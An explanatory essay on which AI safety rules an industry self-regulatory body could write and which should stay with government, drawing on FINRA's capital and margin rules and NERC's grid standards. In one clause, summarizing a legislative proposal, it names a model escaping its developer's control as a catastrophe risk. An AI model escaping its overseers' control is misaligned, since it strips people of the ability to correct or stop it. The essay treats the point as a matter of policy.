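# Which AI Safety Standards an Industry Self-Regulatory Body May Set and Which Remain with Government

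## The three kinds of rule and the ways of sharing them

A self-regulatory organization (SRO) is a private body that writes and enforces rules for the companies in one industry under the supervision of a government agency. The companies fund it and must belong to it. American stock exchanges and brokers have worked under SROs since the 1930s, and Congress later chose similar arrangements for futures trading, the power grid and horse racing. In 2026, Google, its DeepMind chief Demis Hassabis and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent all backed such a body for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. All three used the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the SRO for brokerage firms, as their model.

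These plans are fairly clear about the form of the body but vague about its rules. Under Hassabis's plan, as TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* described it, developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, and would later have to pass the body's assessment to sell in the United States. The plan leaves the content of that assessment mostly open. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) found the same gap in the administration's plan, and the legal scholar Mark Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, complained that the proposals said little about the institutional details that would determine their success. One such detail is which rules the industry body may write. Deciding which safety test result keeps a product off the market gives a body far more power than deciding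 how to run the test. The question was still unsettled in early December 2026, when AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) described a voluntary accord between President Trump and six technology executives, and an incoming Democratic Congress that wanted to legislate.

### Standards, thresholds and capital

A technical standard is a rule on how to measure, test, document or build something. For example, a protocol for testing a model's biological-weapons capabilities specifies which tasks the evaluators give the model, how many attempts and which software tools it gets, whether the evaluators first remove its trained refusals, and how they score the answers. The protocol does not require a developer to hold back a model.

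A binding threshold is a legally enforceable line that determines either whom the rules cover or the measured risk at which a developer must stop, mitigate or report. Anthropic's 2026 proposals, which the law firm Baker Botts summarized in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), contain both kinds. They would cover a company only if it trained very large models and either had annual AI revenue above $500 million or spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research. The government could block a release only if the model posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of a disaster involving a biological weapon, a cyberattack or escape from its developer's control. The disaster would have to leave over 50 people dead or badly hurt, or do damage worth over $1 billion.

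A capital-like requirement is a duty to hold or commit resources against possible harm. For example, a law might require each frontier developer to carry liability insurance up to a stated sum before it releases a model. Such duties are meant to address the fact that a company cannot pay out more than it has. *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026) describes this as a weakness of ordinary lawsuits, because developers will discount a catastrophe that would bankrupt them anyway. Thomas does not propose compulsory insurance, but he lists a minimum share of revenue for safety work among the rules that an AI SRO could write, without naming a figure.

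In practice, whoever writes a test also partly controls the threshold. In a hypothetical case from Thomas, the SRO writes both. If a model scores above a set threshold on the SRO's biological-risk benchmark, the developer must run further tests, and poor results lead to mitigation or a blocked release. But even if a statute fixed the threshold at 60 percent of questions answered correctly and left only the questions to the SRO, a harder set of questions could lower a model's score from 65 percent to 55 and clear it for release, with no change to the model or the statute. A threshold in dollars and deaths, such as Anthropic's, avoids this problem, but somebody still has to use test results to forecast damage.

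People who otherwise accept a private body disagree about how much this matters. An August 2026 essay from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, treats standard setting and testing as work well suited to private, competing institutions. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, Council on Foreign Relations, 2026) argues that no AI company's money should influence the specifications that define "safe" and "tested", and that industry should pay for shared testing equipment instead. It also observes that frontier assessment has no settled science, that benchmarks saturate and that nobody reports the uncertainty in results. If this is right, a test protocol for AI involves far more discretion than, say, a method for measuring the strength of steel, and the concern about who pays for it looks well founded.

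### Counting FLOP

Many proposals for deciding who counts as a frontier developer begin with computing power. The unit is the FLOP, a floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of the kind that computers perform in training a model. A common rule of thumb puts the total at

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. A model with one trillion parameters and 17 trillion tokens of training data comes to about 6 × 10¹² × 1.7 × 10¹³, or roughly 10²⁶ FLOP. Thomas proposes exactly this figure as the membership line for an AI SRO, and reckoned in July 2026 that only a handful of models on the market cleared it.

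Counting the operations used in training is practical because a developer can work out the total before training starts, and an inspector can check it against the number of chips and the hours they ran. But the count measures what went into a model and is a weak guide to what the model can do. Better data and training methods yield more ability from the same number of operations, so increasingly capable models can stay below a fixed threshold. A small model trained on the outputs of a large one can acquire much of the large one's skill with a fraction of the computation. The count also leaves out the computation a model uses after training, when it works on a problem.

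Thomas concedes the imprecision and wants a capability test to replace the FLOP line eventually. He would have the supervisor, the government agency above the SRO, update the line, with the SRO only advising. He argues that membership determines both who bears compliance costs and who votes on the rules, so existing members would gain by drawing the boundary to suit themselves. The Cato Institute essay also leaves capability thresholds to a government unit, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates frontier models. By October 2026 the unit had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. Both authors generally favor private rule-writing, so their agreement on this exception is stronger evidence for it.

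### What makes a body an SRO

Lawyers also call the arrangement audited self-regulation. The Administrative Conference of the United States is a federal body that advises on how agencies work. Its 1994 recommendation, *The Use of Audited Self-Regulation as a Regulatory Technique*, defines the term as a delegation of power to a private organization to implement and enforce laws or agency regulations, while the agency keeps powers of independent action and review. Other private bodies lack the delegated power, the agency oversight, or both.

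The Frontier Model Forum, a voluntary trade group through which most large AI developers coordinate on risk, lacks statutory authority, compulsory membership and government oversight, as Thomas points out. A company that dislikes its rules can leave. Rivals who agree to limit their products may also break antitrust law, a risk that a self-regulatory organization's founding statute can remove. In September 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly planning their own "Standards Authority", modeled on FINRA (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). Without a statute, it would have no more power over an unwilling developer than the Forum has.

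A technical standards body writes methods and leaves others to make them compulsory. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government organization that tests frontier models, does similar work. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), the institute offers to help establish practices that might later inform formal standards, and says it does not want to mandate requirements.

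A licensed auditor applies criteria to one company at a time. According to Thomas, California's bill SB 813 would have a state commission license "independent verification organizations", private assessors whose approval would give a developer some protection from liability. The commission would set the standards, developers would have no direct part in writing them, and participation would be voluntary. An SRO differs on each of these points. It may hire or license auditors, but it also has a say in the standards they apply.

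### The case for delegation and the worry about it

The case for an SRO rests on expertise, speed, pay and funding. Much of what a regulator needs to know about training data, training methods and safety tests is proprietary or known only to the people who do the work, and an SRO can borrow those people for its drafting committees. It can also revise a rule in weeks or months. *Governing AI Without Agencies* adds that Congress is slow and factional and that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened agencies' authority to interpret their own statutes. Thomas puts the benchmark salary for a good AI engineer at about $1 million a year, more than any civil-service scale allows. FINRA's $1.3 billion budget comes from industry fees and almost equals that of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees it. Thomas admits that Congress could in theory give an ordinary agency all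 of these advantages, but answers that it never has. His argument relies on how Congress has behaved so far, so it would be weaker if Congress began to act differently.

Members may write rules that suit them, either by asking too little of themselves or by asking too much of newcomers. Nguyen and colleagues compare an industry-funded evaluator with the credit-rating agencies, which took fees from the issuers of the securities they rated and lost public trust in the 2008 crisis. On the risk to newcomers, Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, called himself "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek antitrust exemptions and warned of "moat digging". Steele argues in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework* (2026) that SROs should have only a narrow role beside public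 regulation. Thomas replies that frontier models already cost billions of dollars in computing, so compliance costs keep hardly anyone out, and that independent governors can outnumber industry's, as they do by 12 to 10 on FINRA's board. He also expects rivals to want each other policed, since each rule costs some of them more than others. That argument is good for rules on which members' interests differ, but much weaker for a rule that all of them would find expensive, as compulsory insurance may well be.

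ACUS surveyed programs in 1994 and found that the effective ones typically had three things in common. The industry was organized, expert and motivated to comply; the rules were clear enough to apply objectively to individual cases; and the agency knew enough to audit the private body. ACUS found that the programs agencies had abandoned or never started lacked at least one of these. Frontier developers are certainly expert, but it is much less certain that anyone can yet write clear, objective rules about dangerous capabilities, given the state of measurement that Nguyen and colleagues describe.

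### The life of a rule

Thomas adapts a procedure from American securities law to AI. Under this procedure, an industry body would need official recognition before it could set, for example, a rule on how to test models for biological risk. The U.S. Code's *Registration, responsibilities, and oversight of self-regulatory organizations* requires the SEC to publish notice of a body's application to register and let interested persons comment.

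The SRO then proposes the rule. In Thomas's design, its technical staff draft the rule and its board votes on it. The supervisor may also request a rule on a given subject by a deadline, and may impose its own if the response is inadequate. Thomas thinks this threat is necessary because, without it, the SRO's interest would be to satisfy the statute once and then stop.

The supervisor has the power to approve rules. In the securities industry, a minor change takes effect on publication, and the public then has 60 days to comment, during which the SEC can reverse it. A full revision must wait for comment and approval, which often takes a few months. In April, Thomas wanted updates to AI testing benchmarks to take effect the same way as minor changes. This deserves some suspicion, since a new benchmark can make a threshold stricter or looser even if its number stays the same. His July plan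 is stricter and requires the supervisor's approval for every new rule. He bases this on the private nondelegation doctrine, the constitutional rule that private parties may help to regulate only while they remain subordinate to a public authority.

A supervisor's power to amend rules is separate from its power to approve them. The SEC can "abrogate, add to, and delete from" an SRO's rules, though it seldom edits them, and some courts have indicated that the Constitution requires the supervisor to have this power. Thomas would limit a supervisor's edits to subjects the statute assigns to the SRO, so that a politically motivated agency could not take over the drafting.

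Enforcement begins with the SRO's examiners, who inspect the developer's tests and records. If a developer skips a biological test or does it badly, the SRO might order more testing or closer monitoring. The supervisor can enforce the same rule directly, and Thomas expects it to concentrate on large fines and on suspending models already in use. A developer that contests a decision appeals to the SRO's board, then to the supervisor, then to a federal court. The Cato Institute essay would give the SRO less power. A federal agency would make any decision that compels disclosure, punishes a company, suspends a model or shuts a developer out of the market, or would review it promptly and independently before it took effect.

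### Four ways to keep a matter from the SRO

A reserved matter is a subject that the law leaves to a legislature, an agency or the states instead of the SRO. The most direct way to reserve a matter is an express exclusion, in which the statute names things the SRO may not require. For example, an AI statute could bar the SRO from making rules on who counts as a frontier developer. Only the legislature can undo an express exclusion, so it is secure but slow to correct if it is badly drawn.

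An agency can also reserve a subject for itself by issuing its own rule. The SRO may still inspect its members for compliance, but it cannot replace the agency's standard with its own. The SEC's capital rule for brokers has this effect. The agency can revise the rule, or return authority over part of the subject to the SRO, without a new statute.

Under the third method, government sets a minimum that the SRO may raise but not lower. The Cato essay proposes that CAISI set such a minimum for model evaluations. Minimums work well for requirements where a higher number is clearly stricter, such as the length of a testing period or the amount of insurance. They are less useful for test protocols, where people may disagree about which of two versions is stricter. A minimum also guards only against leniency. It would not stop established developers from raising an insurance requirement until no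 newcomer could afford it.

Finally, the supervisor can hold a power of approval or veto over every rule. This is the weakest of the four ways to reserve a subject for government, because the SRO still chooses the subject and writes the text, and the supervisor needs enough knowledge and will to refuse. American constitutional law seems to require something like this veto anyway, so a legislature that wants to protect a particular subject has to add one of the other methods. The strength of the veto can change over time. In the 1930s the SEC's chairman, William O. Douglas, wanted government to "keep the shotgun, so to speak, behind the door" while the exchanges led. By 1975, according to the Cato essay, gaps in the exchanges' performance had persuaded Congress to require federal approval or review for more of their rules and to give the SEC more power to change those rules and write its own.

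## Brokerage: why the capital rule belongs to the SEC and not to FINRA

FINRA writes rules for more than 3,000 brokerage firms, but Congress decided which firms those are. The U.S. Code's *Registration and regulation of brokers and dealers* makes it unlawful to deal in most securities without registering with the SEC, but exempts firms that do all their business inside one state and off the national exchanges. Nearly every registered firm must then join FINRA. Section 15A of the Securities Exchange Act requires FINRA to reject anyone who has not registered. It also forbids FINRA to reject a registered firm because of its volume of business, so a board of large brokers could not exclude small ones for their size.

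### What FINRA may write

According to Thomas, FINRA's rules cover ethical conduct, customer protection, supervision of employees, recordkeeping, fraud, money laundering and systemic risk. Section 15A authorizes all of these through a few broad purposes, such as preventing manipulation, protecting investors and promoting "just and equitable principles of trade". Occasionally Congress picks the subject itself. Since 2006, the statute has required FINRA to have rules on selling securities at military bases, under which the broker must tell the buyer that the federal government does not sponsor the product.

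FINRA may not use its rules to fix members' minimum profits, to set their commissions or other fees, to permit unfair discrimination between customers, or to regulate matters unrelated to the purposes of the Act. It may not burden competition more than those purposes require. It also may not make rules about municipal bond trades, because Congress gave that subject to the Municipal Securities Rulemaking Board.

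Some of these limits date from the start of the arrangement. A U.S. Congress (1938) report on the bill that became section 15A described a system of "cooperative regulation", in which voluntary associations of dealers would police the markets outside the exchanges under government supervision. Such an association brings competitors together and gives them legal power over each other, which could also help them run a cartel. U.S. Congress' *Maloney Act* (1938) therefore barred the associations from fixing minimum profits. The stock exchanges faced no such ban and fixed their members' minimum commissions until 1975.

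Dealers found other ways to keep their profits up despite the bar on fixing profits. Stock prices moved in eighths of a dollar in 1994, when two economists found that dealers on Nasdaq, the market that FINRA's predecessor then ran, almost never quoted many of the largest stocks in odd eighths, such as one-eighth or three-eighths. This kept the gap between the dealers' buying and selling prices at a quarter of a dollar or more. An investor who bought 1,000 shares and sold them at unchanged quotes lost at least $250 to the dealers, compared with $125 if the gap had been one-eighth. The association had no rule requiring this practice, so it had not broken the ban, but the SEC concluded in 1996 that it had failed to police its members. An express exclusion limits the rules an SRO may write, but does little to stop it from overlooking its members' conduct.

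According to Thomas, the scandal led the SEC to require more diverse boards, with seats for the public. *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026), a post on the small blog Bureaucracy Times, reported in November that FINRA had asked the SEC to let industry representatives hold a majority on its board again. If the report is accurate, the SEC's remedy may not last. Thomas cites the current requirement that most FINRA directors be independent of the industry as an example of the SEC's oversight.

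The ban on regulating unrelated matters has turned out to be flexible. In 2019 a federal appeals court upheld a FINRA rule that limits political contributions by brokers who seek business from government officials, because the rule was aimed at corrupt dealing in securities. Most things a company does can be connected to a purpose as wide as protecting investors, and "protecting the public from dangerous AI" would be at least as wide. A legislature that wanted to keep an AI body from regulating the prices developers charge, for example, would do better to exclude prices explicitly in the statute than to rely on a general ban on regulating unrelated matters.

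### How the SEC controls FINRA's rules

Section 19 of the Act, which covers oversight of SROs, gives the SEC 45 days after publishing a proposed FINRA rule to approve it, reject it or open proceedings. The SEC can extend this deadline to 90 days, and proceedings can bring the total to 240. If the SEC misses its deadline, the rule takes effect as though the SEC had approved it. The SEC must also approve any rule that it finds consistent with the Act, even if its staff would have written a different one. Approval is therefore a weaker power than it sounds, because the SEC checks whether the rule is lawful and adequately supported, while FINRA chooses among lawful rules.

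The SEC can impose its own choice by abrogating, adding to or deleting from FINRA's rules. It must first publish the change with its reasons and hear from interested persons, much as it would for a regulation of its own, so it may as well write the regulation itself, as it has done for capital. FINRA has to enforce the SEC's regulations alongside its own rules, so the government can take over writing the rules on a subject without having to hire all the inspectors.

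### The net capital rule

Net capital is roughly the money a brokerage firm would have left if it quickly sold its liquid assets and paid its debts. To calculate it, the firm starts with its net worth, which is assets minus liabilities, and adds certain loans whose lenders have agreed to wait until everyone else has been paid. It then subtracts whatever it could not sell quickly, such as its offices, its software and its unsecured loans to others. It also takes a percentage, called a haircut, off the value of the securities it holds, since prices may fall before it can sell them. The standard haircut is 15 percent for most listed stocks and close to zero for short-term Treasury bills.

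SEC Rule 15c3-1 then compares the result with the firm's debts. Under the basic method,

aggregate indebtedness ≤ 15 × net capital

where aggregate indebtedness means most of the money the firm owes, apart from borrowing that it has backed with its own securities. A firm with $30 million of aggregate indebtedness therefore needs $30 million ÷ 15 = $2 million of net capital. There are also fixed minimums, such as $250,000 for a firm that holds customers' money and securities, and the firm has to meet whichever requirement is higher.

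Suppose this firm has a net worth of $5 million, including $1.5 million in things it cannot sell quickly and $8 million of stocks, on which the 15 percent haircut comes to $1.2 million. Its net capital is $2.3 million, so it passes. If the haircut on stocks were 20 percent, the deduction would be $1.6 million and net capital would be $1.9 million. The firm would have to stop doing business until it found more capital, even though neither its finances nor the 15-to-1 ratio had changed. Whoever sets the haircuts has a good deal of control over the threshold, as does whoever writes the questions in an AI safety test. The SEC keeps both the haircuts and the ratio in its own rule.

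Large firms usually choose an alternative method, which does not depend on aggregate indebtedness. It requires them to hold net capital of at least 2 percent of what their customers owe them, or $250,000 if that is more. A firm whose customers owe it $1 billion needs $20 million in net capital.

FINRA can add to these requirements but cannot relax them. Its Rule 4110 lets it demand more capital from any or all firms that hold customer accounts or settle trades when investor protection requires it. FINRA may also raise the haircut on particular assets. A companion rule applies before such a firm reaches the SEC's limit. If the firm's indebtedness stays above 10 times its net capital for more than 15 business days, it may not expand without FINRA's permission, and above 12 times it must shrink. The firm in the example, at about 13 times, would meet the SEC's ratio but exceed both of FINRA's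 thresholds.

The SEC sets the minimum capital requirement because section 15(c)(3) of the Exchange Act directs it to set one for all brokers and dealers. FINRA can still set requirements above that minimum, since section 15A does not list capital among the subjects FINRA may not regulate. The U.S. Code also allows FINRA to refuse or restrict membership when a firm falls short of "standards of financial responsibility" that FINRA has prescribed. FINRA can suspend a firm immediately if its finances make it unsafe for customers, but it must notify the SEC, which can halt the suspension. (Whether FINRA may expel a firm before the SEC has reviewed the case is the constitutional question in *Alpine v. FINRA*.)

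### Margin: two regulators, two numbers

The rules for customers who borrow from their broker to buy stock are similarly divided between government and FINRA. Congress blamed easy credit for the speculation before the crash of 1929, so in 1934 it gave the Federal Reserve the power to limit how much a customer may borrow at the time of purchase. The Federal Reserve's Regulation T now requires customers to put up 50 percent of the price of most stocks, a figure that has not changed since 1974. FINRA sets the maintenance margin, which is the stake the customer must keep in the account afterward. Its Rule 4210 requires 25 percent of the stock's current value.

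For example, a customer buys $10,000 of stock with $5,000 of her own and $5,000 from the broker. The stock falls to a value V. Her stake is now V − $5,000, and she reaches FINRA's minimum when

V − 5,000 = 0.25 × V

so that V = 5,000 ÷ 0.75, or about $6,667. The stock has lost a third of its value and her stake has shrunk to about $1,667. If it falls any further, she must add money or the broker must sell some of the stock. Brokers may set stricter limits, and many do.

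So FINRA does set one important capital-like number, the maintenance margin requirement. The division of authority makes sense given who would be hurt by bad loans. Credit for stock purchases can affect the whole economy, and Congress gave the central bank authority over it. A maintenance requirement mostly protects the broker that made the loan, so brokers have their own reasons to want an adequate one. Their incentives are imperfect, since a firm that asks for less margin may attract customers from its rivals, but the more cautious firms would want a common minimum for that reason.

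FINRA recently changed part of this rule. Customers who made four or more day trades (buying and selling the same security on the same day) within five business days generally counted as "pattern day traders" and had to keep at least $25,000 in the account. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-10* (2026) announced that standards based on the risk in an account during the day would replace both the trade count and the $25,000 minimum from June 4, 2026, with a phase-in until October 20, 2027. The new standards work alongside Regulation T's initial requirement, as the law firm King & Spalding notes. FINRA had no power to change that requirement.

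The change to the day-trading rules shows roughly how quickly an SRO moves. FINRA asked for comments on the rules in 2024 and filed its proposal on December 29, 2025. The SEC's *Notice of Filing of Amendment No. 1 and Order Granting Accelerated Approval* (2026) is dated April 14, 106 days later. That is fast for the formal stage, but the change will have taken about three years, including the earlier consultation and the later phase-in. Brokers can expect more business when small customers may trade more often, which is a reason to have someone outside the industry approve a change like this.

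For futures on individual stocks, a small part of the market, the U.S. Code requires a futures association to go through the SEC's full approval procedure to lower margin, but lets it raise margin through a lighter procedure in which the SEC may strike the rule down afterward. This seems a sensible model for AI rules where stricter and looser are easy to tell apart, such as a minimum testing period. The SRO could tighten these rules quickly but would have to argue its case before loosening them.

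### How capital moved to the government

The SEC has had a net capital rule since the 1940s, but for three decades it exempted members of the main stock exchanges, including many of the most important firms. It regarded the exchanges' own capital rules as more comprehensive. The largest brokers therefore followed capital rules written and enforced by the exchanges they belonged to.

The arrangement failed in the late 1960s. Trading on the New York Stock Exchange roughly doubled between 1965 and 1968, and brokers' back offices, which still settled trades by moving paper certificates between offices, could not keep up. By December 1968 firms had failed to deliver about $4 billion of securities on time, and the exchange had been closing on Wednesdays so that clerks could catch up. Firms hired staff and bought computers to handle the volume. Then prices and trading fell in 1969 and 1970, and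 firms with these new costs began to lose money. More than 100 member firms disappeared through mergers or liquidation.

The exchange's capital rule should have given warning of trouble and provided a cushion against losses, but it did neither very well. Much of the capital it counted was loans and securities that partners and outside lenders could withdraw at fairly short notice, and many of them did so when the losses started. The exchange was also slow to act against firms that fell short. Suspending a large member would have frightened customers and required the surviving members to pay into the exchange's fund for the customers of failed firms. A lenient reading of the rule postponed both problems. Better drafting alone probably would not have helped, because the body enforcing the rule stood to lose from enforcing it.

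In 1970 Congress created the Securities Investor Protection Corporation, an insurance fund for brokerage customers, and let it borrow up to $1 billion from the Treasury. This gave taxpayers a direct interest in how much capital brokers held. The Securities Acts Amendments of 1975 directed the SEC to set minimum financial requirements for all brokers and dealers by that September. The SEC adopted a uniform net capital rule in June and ended the exemption for exchange members. The amendments also rewrote the whole section on exchanges and set eight explicit conditions for registering an exchange, according to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code.

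The Cato Institute essay calls this gradual shift of authority "the federalization of self-regulation", and the shift continues. In November 2026 the SEC proposed to take direct control of the Consolidated Audit Trail, a database of orders and trades that the SROs run jointly. Newsfile's *SEC Issues Proposal to Restructure the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2026) quotes the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, on persistent concerns about cost overruns, funding and governance. These concerns arose over a highly technical task, which the industry might have been expected to do well. The SEC partly blames the project's decentralized governance, though, and a single AI body might not have that problem.

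### When the SEC let banks use their own models

The government could still change how strict the capital rule was after taking it over. In 2004 the SEC let the brokerage arms of the largest investment banks calculate net capital by using the banks' own statistical models, instead of the standard haircuts, to estimate possible losses on their positions. The SEC expected this to cut the deductions by about 40 percent on average. In the earlier example, a cut of that size would reduce the deduction on $8 million of stocks from $1.2 million to $720,000, and the firm would gain $480,000 of net capital without raising any money.

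The SEC's conditions required the brokerage arm to have at least $500 million of net capital and at least $1 billion before the deductions for risk, and to notify the SEC if its capital before those deductions fell below $5 billion. The parent company also had to accept SEC supervision of the whole group and report its capital by a method similar to the international standards for banks. This gave the SEC information about parent companies it had not supervised before. The five big independent investment banks, Bear Stearns, Goldman Sachs, Lehman Brothers, Merrill Lynch and Morgan Stanley, all joined.

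By late September 2008, Bear Stearns had been sold in a rescue, Lehman was bankrupt, Merrill had agreed to a sale, and Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley were becoming bank holding companies under the Federal Reserve. The SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, ended the supervision programme and said it had become clear that "voluntary regulation does not work". The SEC still lets some large brokers use models to calculate net capital, but the minimums are higher than in 2004.

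People still disagree about how much harm the programme did. Lee Pickard, who ran the SEC's market division when it wrote the 1975 rule, argued in 2008 that the old rule had held the firms' debt to around 12 times their capital, and that the 2004 change let it rise to 30 times or more. Newspapers widely repeated his claim. Erik Sirri, who ran the same division during the crisis, answered in 2009 that the large firms had used the alternative method for decades, so the 15-to-1 limit and its 12-to-1 warning level had not applied to them. The limit also covered only the brokerage arm, while the alarming figures were for the parent company. The Government Accountability Office's data give Sirri considerable support, since several of the five firms were as highly leveraged in 1998 as in 2006.

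Sirri seems to be right that the SEC did not remove a 12-to-1 limit on these banks, but that does not show that the programme was sound. Lower deductions freed capital that the banks could use elsewhere, and leverage rose after 2004. The SEC had also taken on responsibility for the parent companies and then accepted a measure of their capital that failed to show the danger. Shortly before it collapsed, Bear Stearns had assets of about 33 times its equity, so a fall of about 3 percent in their value would have wiped out the equity. The SEC's inspector general found that Bear Stearns had still met the programme's capital requirements.

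The comparable case in AI is developers that run their own safety evaluations. A legislature could set a strict limit on measured risk and still have little control if each developer chose how to measure it. The 2004 programme is also evidence that giving a rule to an agency is not enough. The SEC itself, not an SRO, loosened the deductions after the industry asked it to, and took about eight months to go from proposal to final rule.

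### A narrow role or a broad one

Graham Steele, a former Treasury official, draws on this history of financial regulation in his essay for the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank. Steele accepts that an SRO could be part of AI regulation but never all of it, and worries about locking in a system that benefits a few established companies at the public's expense. His colleague Wilkins (2026), in *Fear Itself*, is more hostile to an SRO and instead wants public power and democratic oversight that include workers and civil society. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, propose that Congress create a new expert agency.

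The opposing argument is that an agency would know too little and move too slowly. In support, Thomas notes that the SEC has repeatedly examined self-regulation and concluded each time that its expertise, flexibility and lower cost outweigh the risk of capture. Those conclusions carry some weight, but the SEC is not a disinterested judge, because it would have to find the money and staff to replace FINRA. The point about speed persuades even some critics of SROs. The Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) notes that the publication had called SROs an "administrative state inside the administrative state" a year earlier, but suggests that a FINRA for AI may be the right fit because the technology moves faster than federal rulemaking.

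The record in brokerage supports Steele on capital. Holding more capital costs every member something, while the benefit goes largely to customers and to whoever pays when a firm fails. Rivals have little reason to press each other for a higher requirement, and when the exchanges were in charge, they had good reason not to enforce the existing one. A required safety budget for AI developers would have the same weakness if an industry body set it. Industry expertise is also a weaker reason to let FINRA set the capital rule than it seems. The SEC sets the minimum, and FINRA's examiners still use what they know about individual firms to demand more, so the public benefits from their knowledge without relying on the industry to set the minimum.

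Brokerage gives less support for keeping a self-regulatory body from writing the other rules. FINRA writes most of the rules on conduct, supervision and records, and Congress has let it keep that role through several scandals. Speed is not a good reason for the government to let a self-regulatory body set the minimum, either. Capital requirements do not usually need revising every few months, though a test for a new hacking technique might.

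The Cato Institute essay argues that such a division is unlikely to stay fixed, because each time government adds approvals and appeals to make the private body accountable, the body loses some of the speed that justified having it. The history since 1934 mostly supports this, but an AI body would have the approvals in place from the start.

FINRA's power to demand more capital from a particular firm may be harder to transfer to an AI body. FINRA has more than 3,000 members, so a broker it orders to raise its capital is unlikely to have much influence over it. Thomas expects an AI body to have perhaps a dozen members, each with a seat on the board. An official who wanted one developer to set aside more money against an accident would be making that demand of a company that helps govern the body, and the other companies on the board would know they might be next. It would probably be safer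 to let the supervisor make such demands as well, without waiting for the SRO to ask.

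## The power grid: a statute that lists what the industry body may not require

Congress let FINRA add to the SEC's capital minimum, but it did not give the power grid's industry body similar freedom. The grid's nearest equivalent to capital is spare capacity, the power plants and lines beyond what customers need on an ordinary day. It costs money all year but helps only when something fails. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes and enforces the rules that keep the grid from collapsing, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) supervises it. The statute that gives them this authority does not let either of them use it to require more capacity.

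### From voluntary to mandatory standards

Utilities founded NERC in 1968, three years after a blackout across the northeastern United States and Ontario. For almost four decades it published standards that utilities followed voluntarily. On August 14, 2003, power lines in Ohio sagged into trees that the local utility had let grow too tall, while a software fault kept the alarms in its control room from sounding. The failure spread and cut off power to about 50 million people. A US-Canadian task force found several violations of NERC's standards, which NERC could not penalize. The task force's first recommendation was to make the standards mandatory.

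Congress added section 215 to the Federal Power Act on August 8, 2005. FERC certified NERC as the official reliability organization on July 20, 2006. NERC also submitted 107 standards, many based on its voluntary rules. FERC approved 83 of them in March 2007, asked for improvements to 56 of those, and made all 83 enforceable that June. An AI body would probably have to start with far fewer tested rules.

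Section 215 requires NERC to be independent of the companies it regulates, but most of the people who draft its standards come from those companies. NERC's *Project Update With PJM* (2025) names nine members of a team revising one security standard, seven of them from utilities such as Exelon and Duke Energy. A draft normally needs a two-thirds majority in an industry ballot before it goes to NERC's board and then to FERC.

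### What section 215 withholds

Under the U.S. Code, a reliability standard can cover the operation and cybersecurity of existing facilities and the design of planned ones. It cannot include a requirement to enlarge facilities or "to construct new transmission capacity or generation capacity". Section 215 also does not authorize NERC or FERC to order such construction, or to set and enforce standards for the "adequacy or safety of electric facilities or services". It does not apply to local distribution lines, or to Alaska or Hawaii.

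Adequacy means having enough supply to meet demand. Planners often measure it by the reserve margin:

reserve margin = (capacity − peak demand) ÷ peak demand

A region with 115 gigawatts of capacity and a peak demand of 100 gigawatts has a margin of 15 percent. If new data centers add 10 gigawatts of demand and nobody builds a plant, the margin falls to 5 ÷ 110, or about 4.5 percent. NERC can make the region's operators prepare for the sudden loss of a large plant and plan rotating outages, but it cannot make anyone build new plants.

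NERC can still require planners to measure a capacity shortage. In 2011 FERC approved a standard that requires planners in a region covering much of the Midwest and mid-Atlantic to calculate how much capacity would keep shortages to one day in ten years. The standard does not require anyone to acquire that capacity, so it remains a technical standard, though one close to a capital-like requirement.

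The states keep most of the powers that section 215 withholds from NERC. Their utility commissions approve many of the plants that utilities build and decide how much of the cost customers will pay. Section 215 preserves a state's authority over safety, adequacy and reliability unless the state's action is inconsistent with a NERC standard. New York may set stricter reliability rules if they do not make power less reliable in other states. When NERC or another affected party claims that a state has exceeded its authority, FERC has 90 days to decide.

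The exclusion in section 215 limits what FERC can do about capacity through reliability standards, but FERC has some influence over capacity through a different part of the Federal Power Act. Several regional grid operators require utilities to buy a set amount of capacity, and FERC reviews these arrangements under its authority over wholesale rates. A federal appeals court upheld this for New England in 2009.

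The statute does not explain why Congress withheld the power to require new capacity. The most likely reason is that states already controlled capacity, since the Federal Power Act had left power plants largely to them in 1935. An order to build also commits customers to paying for a plant for decades, and choosing among gas, wind, new lines and paying people to use less electricity is as much a political question as an engineering one. The industry's incentives are another reason for caution, because a utility that earns a regulated return on whatever it builds may well want a higher capacity requirement, whereas brokers generally want lower capital requirements.

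### How FERC controls NERC's standards

FERC may approve a standard if it finds it just, reasonable, not unduly discriminatory and in the public interest. It must give "due weight" to NERC's technical expertise but may not defer to NERC on how a standard affects competition. For example, if a standard required expensive equipment that large utilities already owned and small generators did not, FERC would give weight to NERC's view on whether the equipment works but would itself judge the harm to the small generators. The same division would be sensible for AI, where developers' engineers know a lot about testing but work for companies that compete with each other.

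A FINRA rule can take effect because the SEC missed a deadline, but a NERC standard cannot take effect because FERC missed one. But FERC has less power than the SEC to change the text, since the SEC can edit FINRA's rules and FERC cannot edit a standard. If FERC disapproves of any part, it must send the standard back to NERC. It can also order NERC to submit a standard on a specific matter, but NERC writes the text. FERC has more control over NERC's own procedures. It may propose changes to them itself and put those changes into effect after public comment.

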